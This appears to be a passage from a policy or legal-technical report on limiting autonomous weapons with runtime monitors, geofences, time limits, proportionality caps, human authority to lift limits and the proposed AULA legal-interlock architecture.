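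Who can make exceptions to a boundary should depend on why it exists. If it separates two friendly units, the main danger in crossing it is hitting the other unit, and the commanders can agree on exceptions beforehand. If it is an international border, a strike on the other side may violate the neighboring state's sovereignty even if the mortar would otherwise be a lawful target. It could also bring another country into the war, so a convoy commander should not be able to waive that boundary alone.

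### When is it acceptable to block too much?

Blocking a lawful attack is usually acceptable when the attacker loses only time or one of several chances, or when another weapon can make the attack. If the convoy has guns with no geofence, its crew can return fire while the geofence holds the munition back. It is also usually acceptable to block attacks on a hospital that has lost its protection, because such cases are rare and a mistake could kill many patients. A force can bar autonomous weapons from ever making these attacks and leave them to people who can watch the building.

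The price rises when the blocked weapon is the only defence that troops have, or when blocks become routine. Suppose a weapon's software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 would be unlawful. The monitor blocks all 20, along with 10% of the 980 lawful ones:

| Lawful attacks blocked | Unlawful attacks blocked | Share of all blocks that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 98 (10%) | 20 | 83% |
| 10 (about 1%) | 20 | 33% |

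In the first row, an officer who overrides every block will be right about five times out of six. That is likely to make overriding a habit, and the officer will then also release all 20 unlawful attacks. Commanders reportedly approved out-of-date targets in this way, to save time, before the Minab strike. Reducing unnecessary blocks can therefore protect civilians even if the monitor catches no more unlawful attacks.

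Pressure to lift limits also comes from soldiers, who can see when a block has left them under fire but rarely learn when one has saved a civilian. Commanders who record why the monitor blocked each attack, and later check a sample of those blocks, will have better grounds for changing a limit than complaints alone.

### What can a monitor enforce?

A monitor cannot enforce some rules, however good its sensors are. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which security policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program as it runs. In the simplest design, the monitor observes each action before it happens and can respond only by halting the program.

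A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, where "bad" means a definite event that nothing afterwards can undo. Formally, if a run σ breaks the property *P*, then σ has a finite beginning τ such that every run starting with τ also breaks *P*.

The monitor has to decide based on what has happened so far. Suppose the weapon is about to take an action that is acceptable only if a further step follows. If the monitor halts the weapon, it may block a run that would have been acceptable. If it lets the weapon continue, the further step may never come, and the action can't be undone. So the monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if every violation becomes certain at some definite point.

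"Never attack outside the zone" and "make no more than three attacks" are safety properties. "Eventually become harmless" is not, because a mine that is live today might deactivate tomorrow, so a violation is never certain. A 120-day deadline makes a violation detectable, since any mine still live after that has broken the limit. But a monitor that can only halt software cannot force the mine to deactivate.

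Schneider's result also requires that the sequence of actions be enough to show whether the rule has been followed (summarised in Basin and colleagues, 2012). Some rules concern many runs at once, such as a rule that no more than 1% of a fleet's attacks hit the wrong object. No single attack satisfies or breaks that rule, so a monitor on one weapon cannot enforce it, though testers can estimate the percentage.

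Basin and colleagues also refined Schneider's model by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A weapon's monitor can prevent the warhead from arming, but it can't stop time from passing or a pedestrian from crossing the road. The rule "No civilian may be within 50 metres at impact" therefore forbids a definite event that the monitor may be unable to prevent. The monitor can only block attacks early, whenever a civilian might come that close before impact.

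#### What edit automata add

Halting the program is a poor model for an aircraft, and Simplex designs already replace the advanced controller's commands instead. *More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can intervene in this way, by suppressing an action without stopping the program or by inserting actions that the program did not request. A monitor that can do both is an edit automaton.

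Suppose a commander wants two munitions to hit a bridge together or not at all, because one alone would endanger people nearby without closing the bridge. Releasing the first munition is right only if the second follows. This requirement isn't a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce it without also forbidding the proper attack. An edit automaton can hold back the first release command until it receives the second, then issue both.

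This works only for actions the monitor can delay. Once the first bomb is falling, the monitor cannot suppress its release. The commands the monitor inserts must also be safe, so designers still need to find a good fallback. Editing commands also gives the monitor no new information about the people below.

#### Rules that are hard to measure

Surrender is hard for a monitor to handle because nobody has a perfect way to detect it. Raised hands might mean surrender, a wave or a man climbing out of a trench. Schneider's result does not explain this difficulty. "Never attack a person who is surrendering" is a safety property, because an attack on such a person is a definite and irreversible event, and a monitor with a perfect surrender detector could block every such attack.

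| Rule | Could a monitor on one weapon enforce it, with perfect information? | Can it get that information? |
|---|---|---|
| Never attack outside the zone | Yes | Usually, within the limits of its navigation |
| Never attack someone who is surrendering | Yes | Only through uncertain recognition |
| Eventually deactivate | Not by halting alone; it needs a deadline and a way to deactivate | Usually, for its own electronics |
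| Keep the fleet's error rate below 1% | No, because the rule concerns many attacks | Not from one weapon, though testers can estimate the rate |

These problems need different remedies. Better cameras might help a weapon recognize surrender, but they would not let one weapon enforce a limit on the whole fleet's error rate. To enforce that limit, the force has to collect results from many attacks and ground the weapons if the error rate rises.

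### What would proportionality need?

The proportionality rule requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and software can help estimate the harm. If there is a 20% chance that a family of four is at home and the blast would kill everyone in the house, the expected number of deaths is 0.8. Both inputs may be badly wrong, but planners can at least state them.

Military advantage is harder to specify for a machine because it depends on the commander's wider plan. Destroying a supply truck may matter a great deal before an offensive and very little after a withdrawal, but the weapon's sensors may detect no difference between the two cases.

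A designer could try to avoid the comparison by capping expected civilian deaths. US commanders have used a number of this kind, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, to decide which strikes needed approval from a more senior officer. As a fixed legal test, it would fail in both directions. With a cap of one expected death:

| Target | Expected civilian deaths | The cap | A likely legal view |
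|---|---|---|---|
| An empty supply truck of little further use | 0.8 | Permits the attack | Excessive |
| A launcher about to fire on a large body of troops | 1.5 | Blocks the attack | Not excessive |

The law sets no fixed ratio between civilian deaths and military advantage, and reasonable commanders may disagree about a close case. A cap on civilian deaths is therefore more useful for deciding when a person must review an attack than for deciding whether the attack is lawful.

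Article 57 also requires attackers to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm where feasible. If they can gain a similar advantage from several objectives, they must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. Suppose an attacker knows that the truck beside the family's house will be on an empty road in ten minutes. If the attacker can wait, striking now may be unlawful even if the harm would not be excessive. If the truck is instead about to unload its ammunition, waiting may not be feasible.

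The weapon's record of the attack could be identical in both cases, with the same position, image, command and impact. A monitor with access only to that record cannot distinguish the lawful attack from the unlawful one, even if it has all the powers of an edit automaton. It would need information about the alternatives, including other weapons and the truck's likely movements. With that information, the remaining difficulty would be measurement and judgement.

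Where several lives depend on a close comparison of harm, advantage and alternatives, a person who knows the present situation should make it. If no such person can be reached in time, the weapon should not attack. A commander could, in theory, write down an answer for every combination in advance, and a monitor could enforce the answers, but the monitor would be applying an earlier judgement, perhaps to a situation that nobody had foreseen.

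### Testing the proposed remedies

#### Narrower zones

Planners could narrow the zone in the town by replacing the 600-metre square with four circles, each with a 50-metre radius centred on one of the four vehicles. We assume that 5,000 people live in each square kilometre and that, as in the earlier example, a weapon's effects can reach 125 metres beyond the area in which it may aim.

| | One square zone | Four circles |
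|---|---|---|
| Area in which the weapon may select a target | 0.36 km² | 0.03 km² |
| People living in that area | 1,800 | About 160 |
| Area that its effects could reach | 0.71 km² | 0.38 km² |
| People living in that area | About 3,500 | About 1,900 |

The circles reduce the number of people the weapon could mistake for a target by about 91%, but the number within reach of its effects by only about 46%. Separate circles also help planners comply with Article 51(5)(a), because planners must consider each vehicle individually. Small circles work less well against moving targets, which can leave them before the weapon arrives. The law still protects a soldier who surrenders beside his vehicle, even though he is inside the circle.

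#### Weapons that attack only objects

In August 2026, the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross repeated their call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots*. Such a ban would remove the hardest recognition problem, because weapons would no longer have to distinguish a fighting soldier from one who is wounded or surrendering on foot.

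But vehicles often have people in or near them. A tank's crew may wave a white flag from the hatch, and medics may be treating casualties beside it. Limiting targets to "objects" is also too loose a rule, because the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was probably looking for propane tanks. The ICRC proposes restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would exclude propane tanks. This would also rule out some lawful attacks, such as one on a civilian truck carrying ammunition, but forces have other ways to stop a truck.

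#### Short time limits

A short time limit leaves less time for the facts to change, but it does not correct errors or omissions made at the start. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was 14 kilometres from the front, just over nine minutes' flight at an assumed 25 metres per second. A ten-minute limit might therefore have allowed the attack, and the locations of the station and the apartment building would have been the same at launch as at impact.

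Time limits also create pressure to accept a less certain match rather than waste the flight. A munition's software should not do this, even with two minutes left and no target found. Designers can prevent it by keeping the recognition threshold fixed or raising it as time runs out.

#### Human authority to lift a limit

A person can respond to facts that nobody wrote into the envelope, so there should be a way to lift some limits. The rules should make it easier to add a restriction than to remove one. For example, anyone who sees a school bus could be allowed to block an attack, but only a named commander could permit an attack on a building listed as protected. That permission should cover one object for a short period and leave every other limit in force.

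This arrangement would help with the misused hospital, and with the mortar if approval came quickly enough. Like an abort command, it needs an authenticated link. If the link fails, existing limits should stay in place. The convoy may then be unable to use its munition, so commanders should plan another defence before the convoy sets out.

People need good information to make good decisions. An officer who has ten seconds to respond to a box labelled "military vehicle", with no picture, can authorise the attack but has little basis for judging it.

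#### Legal instructions that a machine executes

The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'* cites The Economist as reporting that experts think it is possible to encode the Geneva Conventions into AI weapons, but that such proposals are "not on the table" in the treaty talks. In 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI* described a detailed proposal of this general kind, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each AI system, tie it to a responsible person or organisation, and check its actions against written legal instructions.

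For a military system, those instructions would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. A planner would write each order in ordinary language and pair it with rules that a computer can apply. Before the system acts, software called a legal interlock would compare the proposed action with those rules. It could then allow or deny the action, escalate it to a person, or forward it to a central server.

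A dedicated chip would apply the most important rules when the system is out of contact. The paper's worked example is a search and rescue drone in mountains where it is likely to lose its link. The drone's chip checks four rules before each manoeuvre, and a server applies two more once the link returns. For missions without a link, the instructions would fix the area, period and classes of target, and the system's authority would end at those limits.

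Much of this resembles runtime assurance, but AULA adds several useful controls:

- **Two approvals.** Certain attacks could go ahead only if a commander and a legal officer each authorised them.
- **A check on retraining.** An unauthorised change to the learned component could cancel the system's authority, because the version in use would no longer be the one that lawyers reviewed.
- **A one-way learned check.** A learned component could tighten the system's limits or request approval, but it could not grant new authority.
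- **A record.** The system would log each decision and approval against a named officer.

AULA would therefore be a good way to lift a limit on striking a misused hospital, since the permission could name the building, expire automatically and require two signatures. It would be less useful for an unexpected attack when the link is jammed. An escalated request could not reach an officer, so the approvals would have to come before launch. Cancelling an aircraft's authority in flight also leaves open what it should do next, so the "hardware stop" the paper proposes would need a safe fallback.

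*Law at the Speed of AI* leaves legal judgements about distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and accepts that a weapon using AULA would still need an Article 36 review. It also acknowledges that the written rules do not constrain anything they omit. If planners write rules for area, time and vehicle type but forget surrender, the rules do not protect a soldier standing beside a tank with his hands up. Adding a rule against attacking anyone who is surrendering would help only if the weapon could recognise surrender.

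AULA's developers are running simulations that compare harm from AI agents with and without the architecture, but they have not yet published quantitative results. They have left its application to autonomous weapons for a later paper.

In Zaporizhzhia, the AULA interlock would have allowed the attack if the Russian planners' instructions had listed the petrol station as the area and propane tanks as the target class. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once such a drone loses contact, only the inputs made before launch matter for liability. AULA would at least preserve those inputs and the name of the officer who approved them, but a prosecutor could use that record only if the state that launched the drone had kept it and was willing to hand it over.
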